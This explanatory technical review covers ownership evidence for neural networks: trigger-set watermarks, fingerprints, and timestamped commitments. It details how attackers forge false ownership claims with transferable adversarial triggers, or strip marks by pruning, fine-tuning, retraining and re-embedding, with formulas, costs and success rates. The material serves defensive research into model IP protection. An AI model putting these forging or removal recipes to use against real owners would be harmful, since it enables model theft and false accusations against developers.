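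"Forging Model Watermark Evidence with Adversarial Perturbations" also proves that a test based only on a model's behavior cannot distinguish two patterns with the same effect. The proof assumes that the forger can find a second pattern with that effect, so the evidence that forgery works comes mostly from the experiments. The main remedy proposed is a timestamped commitment. If the owner registers a hash of the pattern before publishing the data, the accused developer can still make a rival pattern, but only after that date.

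## If the weights never change, what separates an owner from a forger?

A fingerprint is ownership evidence that an owner extracts from a finished model without changing its weights. Some owners have good reason to prefer a fingerprint to a watermark. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) notes that adding just 20 triggers to an ImageNet classifier can lower its accuracy by half a percentage point, and that an owner can't watermark an older model that is too hard to retrain. But to make a fingerprint, an honest owner runs a gradient attack on the finished model and submits the resulting inputs as evidence, which is almost exactly what a forger does.

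### How an owner extracts a fingerprint

A classifier in effect divides all possible images into regions, one for each label. Two classifiers trained separately put the borders between regions in slightly different places, so images near a border can help tell them apart. IPGuard finds 100 images near the borders of the owner's classifier and records the label that the classifier gives each one. The owner later sends the images to a suspect model and claims it is a copy if enough labels match.

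To make one of these images, a program starts from an image that the classifier assigns to class *i*, picks another class *j*, and follows the gradient to minimize

$$\operatorname{ReLU}\big(z_i(x)-z_j(x)+k\big)+\operatorname{ReLU}\Big(\max_{t\neq i,j}z_t(x)-z_i(x)\Big),$$

where the *z* values are the classifier's raw scores and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The first term reaches zero when *j* leads *i* by at least *k*, and the second when no other class scores higher than *i*. The finished image gets the label *j*, with *i* as the runner-up. This is a targeted attack with a minimum lead and no limit on how much the image may change. Dropping that limit makes it fast. On an ImageNet classifier, Cao and colleagues needed about 76 seconds per image, compared with 20 minutes for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

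With a larger lead *k*, a copy that a thief has pruned or retrained is more likely to keep the label, but an unrelated model is also more likely to assign it. Cao and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10, IPGuard could accept 15 altered copies and reject 80 unrelated classifiers, 50 of which had the same network design as the owner's.

A thief may instead train a new model from scratch on the stolen model's answers. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, found that IPGuard can't recognize such copies. They matched 17.6 percent of its labels, and unrelated models matched 16.3 percent. Their own method looks for images that fool copies of the owner's model and nothing else. The owner trains 18 copies on the model's answers and 18 unrelated models on the true labels, then searches for images with a high score on

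$$\text{Confer}(x;t)=T_{\text{copies}}(x;t)\,\big(1-T_{\text{unrelated}}(x;t)\big),$$

where *T* is the share of models in a group that give image *x* the wrong label *t*. An image that fools every copy and no unrelated model scores 1. The owner keeps images that score at least 0.95.

The separation was weaker on models the search had not used. With the smallest perturbation budget, 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale, copies gave the expected wrong label 85 percent of the time and unrelated models 42 percent. With the largest budget, 0.15, the figures were 98 and 75 percent. Even so, in a test with retrained copies, every copy scored higher than every unrelated model.

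A verifier who applies the rarity formula to that 42 percent (42 matches out of 100, with ten classes) gets 54 bits, even though the models are unrelated. The formula doesn't apply here because the labels came from a model rather than a random key, and models tend to make similar mistakes. Lukas and colleagues therefore set the threshold by experiment, at 63 percent for the smallest budget and 87 percent for the largest.

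### The same steps in different hands

If a forger downloads someone else's classifier and runs IPGuard on it, the classifier will match the resulting fingerprint perfectly, because the fingerprint's labels are the classifier's own outputs. Cao and colleagues require any fingerprint test to accept a suspect model that is identical to the one the fingerprint came from. A match is evidence that the claimant had access to the model or a closely related one, but it doesn't show who trained the model.

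Checking the fingerprint against unrelated models doesn't distinguish an owner from a forger either. A forger with the finished model can also train 18 copies and 18 unrelated models and follow Lukas and colleagues' method. The forger's fingerprint should then fail on unrelated models as reliably as the owner's.

Joint hashing doesn't help an honest owner who refuses to change the weights. Such an owner can't train the model to match the hash, so they must search through about $2^R$ draws, just as a forger must. A threshold high enough to stop the forger would also stop the owner.

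The claimant therefore needs evidence from outside the model, and the obvious candidate is a date.

### Proving who was first

To make a timestamped commitment, the owner hashes their name, the model, the trigger set and a long random number together, and publishes only the hash through a timestamping service or a public ledger. The random number prevents anyone from guessing the other contents and confirming the guess by hashing it. In a dispute, the owner reveals the hashed contents, and the verifier recomputes the hash to confirm that nothing has changed since the registration date.

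Liu and colleagues build their general ownership test around such a commitment. The judge, as they call the verifier, accepts an accusation only if it passes four checks:

- The accuser's own model gives enough of the trigger labels.
- The suspect model gives enough of them too.
- The evidence matches the accuser's commitment.
- The accuser's timestamp is earlier than the suspect's, if the suspect has one.

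Registering a model before releasing it defeats any forger who needs the finished model. If a developer registers a model on March 1 and releases it on March 2, the forger cannot compute a gradient or send a query before March 2, so the forged evidence will have a later date no matter how well it matches.

Registering takes little effort. Poursiami and colleagues suggest that an owner who derives every trigger from a secret key can commit to a hash of the key alone. Liu and colleagues point out that a fingerprint's owner can commit to just the model and generate the fingerprint only if a dispute arises.

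A claimant who commits only to a key could still register a million keys in advance, wait for someone else's model to appear, and reveal whichever key fits it best. One of them would be expected to reach 20 bits by chance. Liu and colleagues' first check makes this much harder, because the accuser must also commit to a model that matches the same triggers. A verifier who accepts keys without a model should require more bits or limit how many keys each claimant may register.

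The larger difficulty is that all developers have to register their models with a timestamp, even if they never intend to accuse anybody. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a timestamp. If the accused developer never registered, the fourth check has nothing to compare. A judge could use the public release date instead, but a company can replace the model behind a paid service without announcing it.

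### Evidence that is older than its victim

A timestamp can't expose forged evidence if the accuser made it before the victim's model existed. Liu and colleagues showed that an accuser can do this by relying on transferability. Models trained for the same task tend to share many weaknesses, so an image that fools several of them will probably fool a later one too.

The accuser needs data similar to what the future victim will use. In the CIFAR-10 version of the attack, the accuser trains a source model and ten helper models, then takes 100 images and alters each one to fool all eleven models at once. With $J_A$ for the source model's loss and $J_k$ for the loss of helper *k*, the attack uses the combined loss

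$$J_A(x,y)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}J_k(x,y),$$

so the source model counts as much as all *n* helpers together. If any wrong label will do, *y* is the true label and the attack raises the loss. If the scheme fixes the label, *y* is that label and the attack lowers the loss. It takes 100 signed steps and may change each color value by up to 16/255, twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10. The accuser then commits to the images and their labels, and waits for someone to release a model.

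Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 ownership schemes and attacked six. Four of them show how little the accuser has to change:

| Scheme | What an honest claimant does | What the false accuser does |
|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues' watermark | Gives images random wrong labels and trains the model on them | Alters the images until unrelated models mislabel them |
| DAWN | Keeps a record of the queries it deliberately answered wrongly | Alters the queries so that unrelated models give those wrong answers |
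| Lukas and colleagues' fingerprint | Looks for images that fool copies but not unrelated models | Looks for images that fool unrelated models too |
| Dataset inference | Shows that a suspect model treats the owner's training images differently from public ones | Alters the "training images" so that any model would treat them differently |

The other two were entangled watermarks, which tie the mark to features the model needs for its normal task, and a blind watermark, whose triggers look like ordinary images.

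In the hardest setting, the accuser and the victim used different network designs and separate training data. The next table gives the share of forged triggers that the victim's model matched in that setting. The threshold beside each figure is the lowest score among known copies, which is the strictest of the three thresholds described earlier. The table omits dataset inference because that method doesn't count matches.

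| Scheme | CIFAR-10 matches | CIFAR-10 threshold | ImageNet matches | ImageNet threshold | Amazon matches | Amazon threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | 94.3% | 48% | 72.6% | 32% | 68.4% | 59% |
| Entangled watermarks | 69.3% | 64% | 87.6% | 63% | 68.0% | 2% |
| Blind watermark | 94.3% | 100% | 72.6% | 100% | 68.4% | 56% |
| DAWN | 69.3% | 76% | 87.6% | 82% | 68.0% | 45% |
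| Lukas and colleagues | 94.3% | 87% | 72.6% | 46% | 68.4% | 36% |

Every false claim passed the middle threshold, the average for unrelated models and known copies. Liu and colleagues say that only the blind watermark held at the strictest threshold, but their figures show that DAWN also held on CIFAR-10 in this setting and that the blind watermark failed against Amazon's model.

The blind watermark's success on the other two datasets is less useful than it looks. Its threshold there was 100 percent because every known copy matched every trigger. At that threshold, a single mismatch would be enough to reject a false claim, but a thief could also escape by altering the stolen model so that it no longer matched one trigger.

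The accuser doesn't need an especially good model. On CIFAR-10, a source model with 75.0 percent accuracy passed every middle threshold against a victim with 86.3 percent accuracy. When the two models had the same design but still used separate data, the match rates rose to between 98 and 100 percent.

### The claim against Amazon

The Amazon columns refer to Rekognition, a commercial service that detects facial features. Liu and colleagues knew nothing about its training data or design. They trained a source model and two helper models on CelebA, a public collection of face photographs, and about 68 percent of their forged triggers matched the service's output.

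This is a striking demonstration on a real product, but weaker evidence than the CIFAR-10 results. The task had only two labels, so a random key would match about half the time. For 68 matches out of 100, the rarity formula gives 12 bits, well short of the 20-bit example threshold. On CIFAR-10, even the lower figure of 69 matches would give 148 bits. Passing the 2 percent threshold for entangled watermarks is also weak evidence, because the threshold is very low and even genuine copies barely kept that mark on the face task.

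The dataset inference result is more convincing because it had a control. Rekognition scored 0.0 on an honest version of the test, which suggests that Amazon had not trained on CelebA, but 99.9 on the forged version.

Joint hashing should stop this accuser as well, but none of the attacked schemes uses it. The helper models can predict which wrong label a future model will give an image, but the accuser would still need about $2^R$ draws to make the hash match those predictions. Per-image hashing would not help, since the accuser can bypass it by flipping bits. Liu and colleagues tested neither kind of hashing, so both points are inferences from how the rules work.

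### What a false claim costs

On one V100 graphics processor, making the 100 triggers took about 14 minutes for CIFAR-10, 11 to 19 minutes for ImageNet and 9 to 11 minutes for the face task. Training the helper models takes longer:

| Task | Helper models | Time to train each | Total for the helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18 minutes | 3 hours |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 8 | 11 minutes | 1.5 hours |
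| Faces | 2 | 67.5 minutes | 2.25 hours |

The accuser does this work once and can then use the same triggers against every later model for the same task. The main constraint is the need for data resembling the victim's, which Liu and colleagues assume the accuser has. They do not establish whether the attack would work against models trained on rare or private data, which may be the models most worth claiming.

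### Images that are too easy

Some fingerprints compare a suspect model's outputs with the owner's on ordinary images and don't depend on the models making mistakes. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, attacked three of these by reversing the gradient method, taking one signed step that lowered the loss on the true label. This made each image abnormally easy to classify. Unrelated models then all gave the right answer with high confidence, so their outputs looked alike.

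The attack worked best against ModelDiff. On photographs of dogs, the average distance between unrelated models and the source fell from 0.131 to 0.093, while genuine copies averaged 0.108, so the unrelated models appeared closer to the source than the copies did. Against a second method, Zest, the distance fell from 0.177 to 0.114, still above the 0.095 for genuine copies. The third, SAC, barely separated unrelated models from copies even without an attack.

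Shao and colleagues blame the lack of a fixed target, because any inputs will do as long as two models respond alike. In their alternative, the owner alters the test images until the model's responses match a chosen signature, a string of values that are each −1 or 1. A suspect model has to reproduce that signature. They report that this stopped all the false claims they tried, with no false alarms on unrelated models. But fixing a target doesn't prevent transfer by itself. DAWN also fixes the wrong label in advance, and Liu and colleagues' forged triggers still reached 69 percent on CIFAR-10.

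### What a judge can check

The most promising defense against Liu and colleagues' attack is for the judge to train several unrelated models and test the accuser's triggers on them. If all of those models test as stolen, the judge rejects the claim. This test should make honest and forged evidence easy to tell apart. On CIFAR-10, no unrelated model matched more than 10 percent of an honest trigger set made by Adi and colleagues' method, or more than 28 percent of an honest fingerprint made by Lukas and colleagues' method. An unrelated model matched the forged triggers 94.3 percent of the time.

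This test depends on timestamps. Without them, the accuser could wait for the victim's model and tailor the triggers to it, so that they would not work on the judge's models. An accuser who must timestamp the evidence before seeing the victim's model needs triggers that work on models in general, and the judge can then expose the forgery by trying them on his own models.

The judge needs suitable training data and has to pay to train the models, but can reuse them in many disputes. A CIFAR-10 classifier takes 18 minutes to train, so a few cost almost nothing, but most courts could not afford to train several unrelated versions of a large commercial model. An accuser could also submit many claims to learn how the judge's models behave, then look for triggers that fool other models but not the judge's. Liu and colleagues suggest limiting the number of claims or charging for each one.

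The judge could also choose the triggers. This seems to suit fingerprints much better than watermarks, because the judge can wait for a dispute and then run the extraction on the model the accuser registered. Every watermark owner would have to get a trigger set from the judge before training, even though most will never have a dispute. Even with fingerprints, the judge still has to trust that the accuser didn't train the registered model in some unusual way to influence the result. The approach doesn't work for DAWN, whose triggers come from customers' queries, or for dataset inference, because the accuser can tamper with the training data beforehand.

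A cryptographic proof that the accuser followed the official procedure has a similar weakness. For a watermark, the accuser can choose adversarial images first and then follow every later step correctly. For a fingerprint, the proof would also have to cover the model's training, which Liu and colleagues call overwhelmingly expensive.

An option specific to DAWN is to have customers digitally sign their queries, so that an accuser can't alter an image afterward without invalidating the signature. Signing every query would be slow, so a customer could periodically sign one hash that covers a large batch. But an accuser can ask a friendly customer to submit images that are already adversarial. Liu and colleagues propose holding the customer who signed such queries responsible, but admit this may not always be realistic.

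### A watermark in an add-on

*Defending Against Ambiguity Attacks* (Hao and Huang, 2026) leaves the original model's weights unchanged and puts the watermark in a separate add-on. The add-on uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which attaches a small number of new weights to a model's existing layers. The owner trains only these new weights, which amount to between 0.16 and 1.69 percent of the model's weights, and switches them on only to verify ownership. Customers use the original model, so the accuracy they see is unchanged by design.

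The owner doesn't keep a fixed trigger set. A secret key can turn any two ordinary images into a group of six triggers:

1. A program mixes the first image equally with six versions of the second, one for each possible order of its red, green and blue channels.
2. It hashes the key together with the average color of each mixture, which selects 16 pixels, and turns those pixels white.
3. It adds up the coordinates of the white pixels, and the remainder after dividing by the number of classes determines the label.

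A model passes a group only if it gets all six labels right. With the add-on switched on, the models passed every group on four datasets and 96 percent of groups on the fifth.

Hao and Huang then tried forging groups without the key. The table shows the largest share of eight groups that passed in any attempt.

| What the forger knows | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Food-101 | Caltech-101 | Caltech-256 |
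|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pixel positions | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 14 of the 16 positions | 25% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 15 of the 16 positions | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 positions, and the last one off by one square | 62.5% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 50% |

Hao and Huang don't name a passing threshold for these tests, but the last row suggests it should be above 75 percent. The forger in that row is not very realistic, since someone without the key has no obvious way to learn 15 positions. The trials don't include a forger who uses the model's answers to guide the search, a more practical danger that Hao and Huang acknowledge.

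Whether such a search succeeds depends on who picks the ordinary images. If the claimant does, a forger can invent a key, take any two images and change one pixel, which alters the average colors and redraws all six labels. With ten classes, about one draw in a million will match the model's outputs. Hao and Huang's computer, which had a consumer graphics card, tested 300 CIFAR-10 triggers in 0.19 seconds. At that speed, a forger who stopped testing each group at its first wrong label could find eight matching groups in about an hour and a half. With 100 classes, finding a single group would take decades.

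If the verifier picks the images after the claimant has committed to a key, the forger can't adjust anything, and 48 labels would have to match by luck. In Hao and Huang's experiment with leaked evidence, the verifier likewise asked for triggers made from new images, and a forger who copied white pixels and labels from old triggers passed no groups. Under two older schemes with fixed triggers, replayed evidence scored the same as the owner's original submission, with 86 to 100 percent of groups passing.

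Their comparison with those older schemes under random guessing is harder to interpret. They report that a forger matched up to 51 percent of 300 triggers on CIFAR-10 under the hash-chain protocol of Zhu and colleagues. If a hash had drawn the labels evenly from ten classes, the chance of matching that many would be below one in 10⁷⁰. The protocol or attack they tested must differ from the original, so the figure doesn't show that hash chains are weak.

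### If the thief serves only the original model

The add-on scheme offers no evidence against a thief who copies all of the original model's weights and serves the model without the add-on. Because that model was never trained on the triggers, it would match the key's labels about as often as any unrelated model. Hao and Huang acknowledge that they would not expect a copy trained on the public service's answers to carry the watermark, and the same reasoning applies to a direct copy of the model behind that service.

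An owner who obtained the thief's weights could attach the add-on and show that it works, but anyone else with the weights could train their own. On CIFAR-10, the training took 3.6 minutes, after a 7.6-minute search for a good layout. A working add-on shows only that someone trained it for this model. The owner would still need an early timestamp to show that the model was theirs.

The scheme helps if the thief takes both the model and the add-on and leaves the add-on switched on, though a thief has little reason to do that. An owner worried about theft of the served model would do better to register it and extract a fingerprint if a dispute arises.

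### Fingerprints of language models

Researchers who study language models often call any method of identifying a model a "fingerprint" and reserve "watermark" for marks in generated text. Chain & Hash is called a fingerprint, but it fine-tunes the model to give answers chosen by a hash, so it is a watermark in the sense used here. Its rule for competing claims uses public releases to establish dates. Suppose one company publishes a model, a second fine-tunes it, and a third fine-tunes the second company's version. The first two companies may both be able to claim the third company's model. Russinovich and colleagues would have the first company show that its mark is already present in the second company's version.

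Other methods leave the weights unchanged and search for a prompt that makes the model give an unusual answer. TRAP looks for text that makes a model reply with a particular number when asked for a random one, and ProFLingo looks for text that makes a model answer simple questions wrongly in a chosen way. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) groups such prompts with adversarial images and says they still work after minor changes to the model. It also describes LLMPrint, which uses prompts to force consistent preferences between words and is meant to survive fine-tuning.

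These owners are in the same position as an owner who uses IPGuard. Anyone can run the same prompt search on a model with public weights, so a prompt found after the release is not evidence of who trained the model. A prompt registered before the release would be good evidence, unless it also works on unrelated models. The judge can test that by trying the prompt on other public models, which takes far less compute than training new ones.

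The clearest false claim against a language-model fingerprint targeted HuRef, which calculates its fingerprint from a model's weights and the internal representations of some input tokens (the words or word fragments a model reads). *SELF* (2025) describes how an attacker can choose those tokens by optimization. The fingerprints of Qwen1.5-7B and Llama2-7B looked unrelated with ordinary tokens, as they should, but became highly similar with the optimized ones, although nobody had altered either model.

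The weakness is again that the claimant chooses the inputs. A judge could presumably fix this by choosing the tokens instead. *SELF* goes further and uses no inputs, calculating its fingerprint only from mathematical properties of the weights. Unrelated models had clearly different fingerprints. But the judge needs the suspect's weights, which a company running a paid service will not want to hand over.

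*iSeal* (2025) is designed for a judge who can only send prompts. It lists false ownership claims among the weaknesses of earlier fingerprints and addresses them with a secret encoder that the owner keeps outside the model. The owner trains the model to respond correctly to prompts that have passed through this encoder, so someone who steals the model still lacks the encoder needed to pass the test. Like Chain & Hash, this method changes the weights. The owner must also legally register the original model at the start.

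## How does forging compare with pruning, fine-tuning and re-embedding?

A forger fits evidence to a model without changing the model. A thief with a stolen copy can instead change the model so that the owner's evidence no longer fits. Bao and colleagues point out that forging preserves the model's accuracy, whereas pruning or re-embedding may require extra data and computing and make the model worse. They did not measure these drawbacks, but other researchers have.

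Pruning sets some weights to zero. Engineers normally use it to shrink a network, but a thief uses it in the hope of zeroing the weights that store the odd labels. Fine-tuning trains the stolen model a little longer on ordinary data, which may overwrite the odd labels because that data doesn't include them. To retrain from queries, the thief trains a new network on the stolen model's outputs for many pictures. Those pictures probably don't include the owner's triggers, so the new network may never learn them. Re-embedding trains the thief's own mark into the stolen model, which may or may not erase the owner's.

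### Forged triggers in 100 seconds

In *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, Fan, Ng and Chan (2019) measured how much effort it takes to forge watermark evidence against Adi and colleagues' scheme. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with a genuine trigger set, then froze its weights. To make the forged set, they picked random images, gave each a random label, and added a faint noise pattern. They then adjusted the noise by gradient descent until the model gave the assigned labels.

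Forging the images took 100 seconds, about 5 percent of the time needed to train the model, and used none of the training data. The model gave every forged image its assigned label, as it did for every genuine one.

Fan and colleagues then fine-tuned the model for two other tasks, which weakened the genuine and forged evidence about equally. After fine-tuning for CIFAR-100, the model still gave the assigned label for 25.0 percent of the genuine images and 27.8 percent of the forged ones. After fine-tuning for Caltech-101, another photograph collection, the figures were 43.6 and 46.8 percent. A verifier therefore can't expose this kind of forgery by checking which set of images better keeps its assigned labels when the model is changed.

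These labels were random and did not come from a hash, so the experiment corresponds to Kallas and Furon's Level 0. Per-image hashing would have added a few milliseconds of bit-flipping.

### Pruning tends to ruin the model first

*An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking* (2025) explains why pruning might remove a watermark. The watermark typically depends on a small group of neurons, while ordinary accuracy depends on many more, so a thief who pruned the right few could erase the watermark and keep a usable model. But the thief doesn't know which neurons to prune, and pruning has mostly failed without that knowledge.

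Kallas and Furon pruned models by setting randomly chosen weights to zero, at rates of up to 99 percent. The highest rates removed the watermark but made the model useless. When they pruned only the last layers, the owner's score dropped below 20 bits only after accuracy had fallen by at least half on CIFAR-10 and from 99 percent to about 80 percent or less on MNIST.

Choi and colleagues tested pruning on five schemes: their own ChainMarks, Adi and colleagues' scheme, and three from *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking* (2018). They counted an attack as successful only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its original accuracy and the mark fell below the decision threshold. Pruning failed against all five schemes on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

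Lee and colleagues pruned 55 watermarked models, covering eleven schemes on five datasets. Only seven models fell below 80 percent on their trigger labels without losing more than five points of accuracy. A thief who knew the scheme and made imitation triggers to locate the neurons responsible for the watermark damaged five more.

### When is a weakened mark gone?

Fine-tuning weakened the watermark much more in one study than in another. Kallas and Furon fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 model for 30 passes through the data, and it still matched 37 of its 40 triggers. Lee and colleagues cut Adi and colleagues' mark from 100 matches out of 100 to 60 in only ten passes. The two studies tested different schemes, but Lee and colleagues also set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, 50 times higher.

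They required 80 matches, so they counted a mark with 60 as removed. But 60 matches out of 100 with ten classes score 112 bits by the rarity formula. Joint hashing with an 84-bit threshold would require only 53 matches, so this mark would still prove ownership, as would the 54 matches left by the better-informed version of the attack. Choi and colleagues used much lower thresholds, which may be why they found that the same scheme withstood every kind of fine-tuning they tried.

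Retraining from queries does more damage to the watermark. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the thief trained a new model on half the CIFAR-10 test set (5,000 photographs) and on CIFAR-100 pictures labeled by the stolen model. The new model matched 24 of Adi and colleagues' 100 triggers, for a score of only 15 bits. A larger trigger set might have given the owner enough evidence, since matching the same share of 1,000 triggers would have scored about 122 bits.

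*SEW* (2026) notes that this attack needs far more data than fine-tuning or pruning, even when the thief uses unrelated or AI-generated pictures. Lee and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy too much on datasets with many classes, such as CIFAR-100.

In Choi and colleagues' tests, where the thief had the full training set, transfer learning was the only removal attack that defeated all five watermarking schemes on both datasets. The thief starts with a network already trained for another task and trains it on the stolen model's answers. The paper doesn't report the resulting accuracy, but an attack on ChainMarks counted as successful only if the model kept at least 82 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.5 percent before the attack. Averaged over all the attacks tested, accuracy fell from 91.5 to 78 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 68.3 to 68 percent on CIFAR-100. The share of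 matching triggers fell from 100 percent to 67 percent on CIFAR-10 and 34 percent on CIFAR-100.

Even so, transfer learning only just succeeded against ChainMarks on CIFAR-10. After the attack, a random seed had a 1.2 percent chance of doing as well as the owner's, and the limit was 1 percent. For the attacks that failed, the chance ranged from 0.6 percent down to one in 100 million. At the strictest limit Choi and colleagues recommend, one in a million, at least one of those attacks would have succeeded too. (These probabilities are hard to reconcile with an average of 67 matches out of 100, which by their own formula should be far rarer.)

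Removal may also be reversible. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, for some types of trigger, retraining a fine-tuned model on its original training data can restore the watermark, even without the triggers. An owner would need the thief's weights to try this.

### Removing a mark with 5 percent of the data

One of the strongest recent removal attacks uses the same tool as the forger. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Class-feature Watermark*, observed that many marks consist of ordinary photographs with a pattern added and a new label assigned. The model must therefore have learned a border between each photograph and its marked version. Their attack tries to scramble those borders:

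1. The thief takes some ordinary photographs and alters them heavily with FGSM, the one-step gradient attack.
2. The thief gives the altered photographs random labels.
3. The thief fine-tunes the model on these and on correctly labeled photographs, while pushing the last layer's weights away from their old values.

In the CIFAR-10 tests, the thief had 5 percent of the data. The attack cut the share of matching triggers from 96.5 to 7.6 percent against a scheme called MEA-Defender, and accuracy fell by half a point. Against another scheme, Blend, matches fell from nearly 100 to 9.8 percent and accuracy fell by 1.15 points. For entangled watermarks, matches fell by 91 points and accuracy by half a point. None of eight older removal methods worked on every watermark.

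Xiao and colleagues did not test the attack on abstract pictures, random noise or hash-derived labels. Images that look nothing like ordinary photographs may be harder to attack this way. Some schemes also make removing the watermark damage the model. *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (2025) describes one that mixes the watermark into the weights used for the main task. When its developers tried one of those eight older methods on an ImageNet model, accuracy fell to 0.12 percent, about the level of random guessing.

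To counter their own attack, Xiao and colleagues train the model to put pictures from several unrelated classes into one class. On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered the verifier's measure of this mark only from 100 to 96.7 percent. Lee and colleagues also recommend a single label for all triggers, because the two schemes that used one were the hardest to remove by ordinary fine-tuning.

This advice conflicts with hash-derived labels, which must vary from image to image. If all the triggers share one label, a hash can determine only that label, and a forger would need about ten draws to get any particular class. Xiao and colleagues rely on a timestamp instead. An owner who wants both protections may have to accept a mark that is easier to weaken and compensate with more triggers.

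A thief can also hide a watermark without removing it. Lee and colleagues trained a filter to detect images unlike the model's usual inputs, so that the thief could answer those with random labels. For 38 of the 55 models, the filter distinguished trigger images from ordinary ones with at least 85 percent accuracy. This method leaves the model's weights unchanged and affects few ordinary customers.

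### Writing a second mark

Hashing doesn't prevent re-embedding. The thief can choose new images, compute their labels by the official rule, and train the stolen model to output those labels, exactly as an honest owner would. This requires no search, even under joint hashing. The only evidence against the thief would be the owner's earlier date or surviving mark.

*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* compares re-embedding and forging for watermarks stored in a model's weights, which a verifier reads directly. Its scheme, NeuralMark, hashes a secret key into a 256-bit watermark. The same bits determine which weights carry the watermark, so the owner's and the thief's watermarks mostly occupy different weights.

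In the re-embedding test, the thief had the original training data and made 100 passes through it, half as many as the owner. The thief adapted a CIFAR-100 model to CIFAR-10 while embedding a new watermark at up to 1,000 times the usual strength. At the highest strength, only 50 to 59 percent of the owner's bits were correct under three older schemes, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, while all of them were correct under NeuralMark.

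When the thief adapted a CIFAR-10 model to CIFAR-100, raising the strength to 1,000 times the usual level cut one older watermark from 98 to 57 percent of its bits, while accuracy fell only from 73.0 to 70.7 percent. The thief could damage NeuralMark by raising the learning rate, but accuracy had dropped to 52 percent by the time the watermark was down to 61 percent of its bits.

In the forging test, the attacker froze the weights and used gradients to search for a key that would produce a chosen mark. This worked perfectly against two of the three older schemes. Against NeuralMark, the attacker tried only ten random marks, which is a weak test. The better evidence that NeuralMark resists forging is its threshold of about 226 correct bits out of 256, which a random key reaches with a probability below $2^{-128}$.

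The conference version of *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* shows why the hash must also select the weights. If claimants could choose them freely, a forger could hash any key and then pick weights whose signs matched the result.

Watermarks in a model's weights have a further weakness. *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 attack that adds dummy neurons and rearranges the rest without changing any output. A verifier who looks for the mark in its usual place then finds the wrong weights. The attack wouldn't affect a trigger set, because the model still gives the same answers. Jiang and colleagues built a tool that detects the dummy neurons and restores a readable layout, and they report that it recovered the mark every time.

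### The attacks side by side

The table gives one measured example of each attack, plus a calculated row for joint hashing. The marks, datasets and thresholds differ, so the rows show roughly what each approach requires but don't rank them.

| Attack | Access needed | Data | Computing | Accuracy lost | Owner's mark afterward | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forging with random labels, Fan and colleagues | Weights | Any images | 100 seconds | None | Unchanged | A false claim to the model |
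| Forging under joint hashing at 84 bits (calculated) | Weights | Any images | About $2^{84}$ draws | None | Unchanged | Nothing in practice |
| Pruning, Kallas and Furon | Weights | None | Very little | At least half on CIFAR-10 | Below 20 bits | A ruined model |
| Fine-tuning, Lee and colleagues | Weights | 5,000 photographs and unrelated pictures | 10 passes | At most 5 points | 60 of 100 triggers match | Weaker evidence against the thief |
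| Fine-tuning on heavily altered photographs, Xiao and colleagues | Weights | 5% of the dataset | Not reported | About 0.5 to 1.2 points | Under 10% of triggers match | A usable model without a working mark |
| Retraining from queries, Lee and colleagues | Outputs | 5,000 photographs and unrelated pictures | A new training run | At most 5 points | 24 of 100 triggers match | A usable copy with a weak mark |
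| Transfer learning, Choi and colleagues | Outputs | Full training set | Not reported | At most a tenth of the original accuracy | Below the threshold | A usable copy without a working mark |
| Re-embedding in the weights, *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* | Weights | Full training set | 100 passes | About 2 points in one test | 50–59% of bits correct in older schemes, 100% in NeuralMark | A second mark, sometimes the only readable one |

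### Is forging cheaper and free of side effects?

Bao and colleagues are right that forging has an advantage over removal in accuracy, because it doesn't change the model's weights, and in data, at least for ordinary classifiers. But the best removal attacks now reduce accuracy by about a point or less and need only a small share of the data, so forging's advantage is smaller than their comparison suggests.

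Whether the claim about computing holds depends on the label rule. With random labels or per-image hashing, forging takes minutes. Retraining takes much longer. Choi and colleagues needed two hours to train a CIFAR-10 model on an older graphics card. At that speed, ten passes of fine-tuning on a full-sized training set would take about six minutes, close to the time forging takes, and pruning would take less time than either. Under joint hashing with a sufficient threshold, forging requires far more computation than any other attack in the table. Bao and colleagues leave the hash search out of their comparison.

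Forging also has side effects, but they appear in the evidence instead of the model. In Bao and colleagues' experiment, purification stripped most of the forged labels. A verifier could also try Lee and colleagues' filter on a claimant's images. One of their eleven schemes uses adversarial images as triggers, and the filter told these from ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs with 100 percent accuracy. However, stronger attacks have since beaten the detector on which they modeled the filter.

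The forger's other problem is that the owner's mark still works. Whether this matters depends on what the forger wants.

### Who gains from a second claim?

Lee and colleagues see no point in forging or re-embedding a mark while the owner's mark still works. When both sides have matching evidence, they suggest, a judge could ask each for a working model that matches neither trigger set. The owner can supply the version from before the marking, but the thief stole the model after it was marked and has no such version. They add that a thief who could make an unmarked model would have used it, and the dispute would never have arisen. Courts could borrow this test from image watermarking, where a judge can ask for the unmarked original picture.

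*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* similarly argues that after re-embedding, the owner can produce a copy with only the owner's mark, while all the thief's copies contain both marks. Yet the paper's criteria count a forgery as successful if the forged mark passes verification, even though the owner's mark is untouched.

The judge's test requires an unmarked version of the model, which some owners don't have because they trained the model on the triggers from the start. Choi and colleagues chose that method because it makes the mark harder to remove. Such an owner would have to train a second model, which could be very expensive for a large system.

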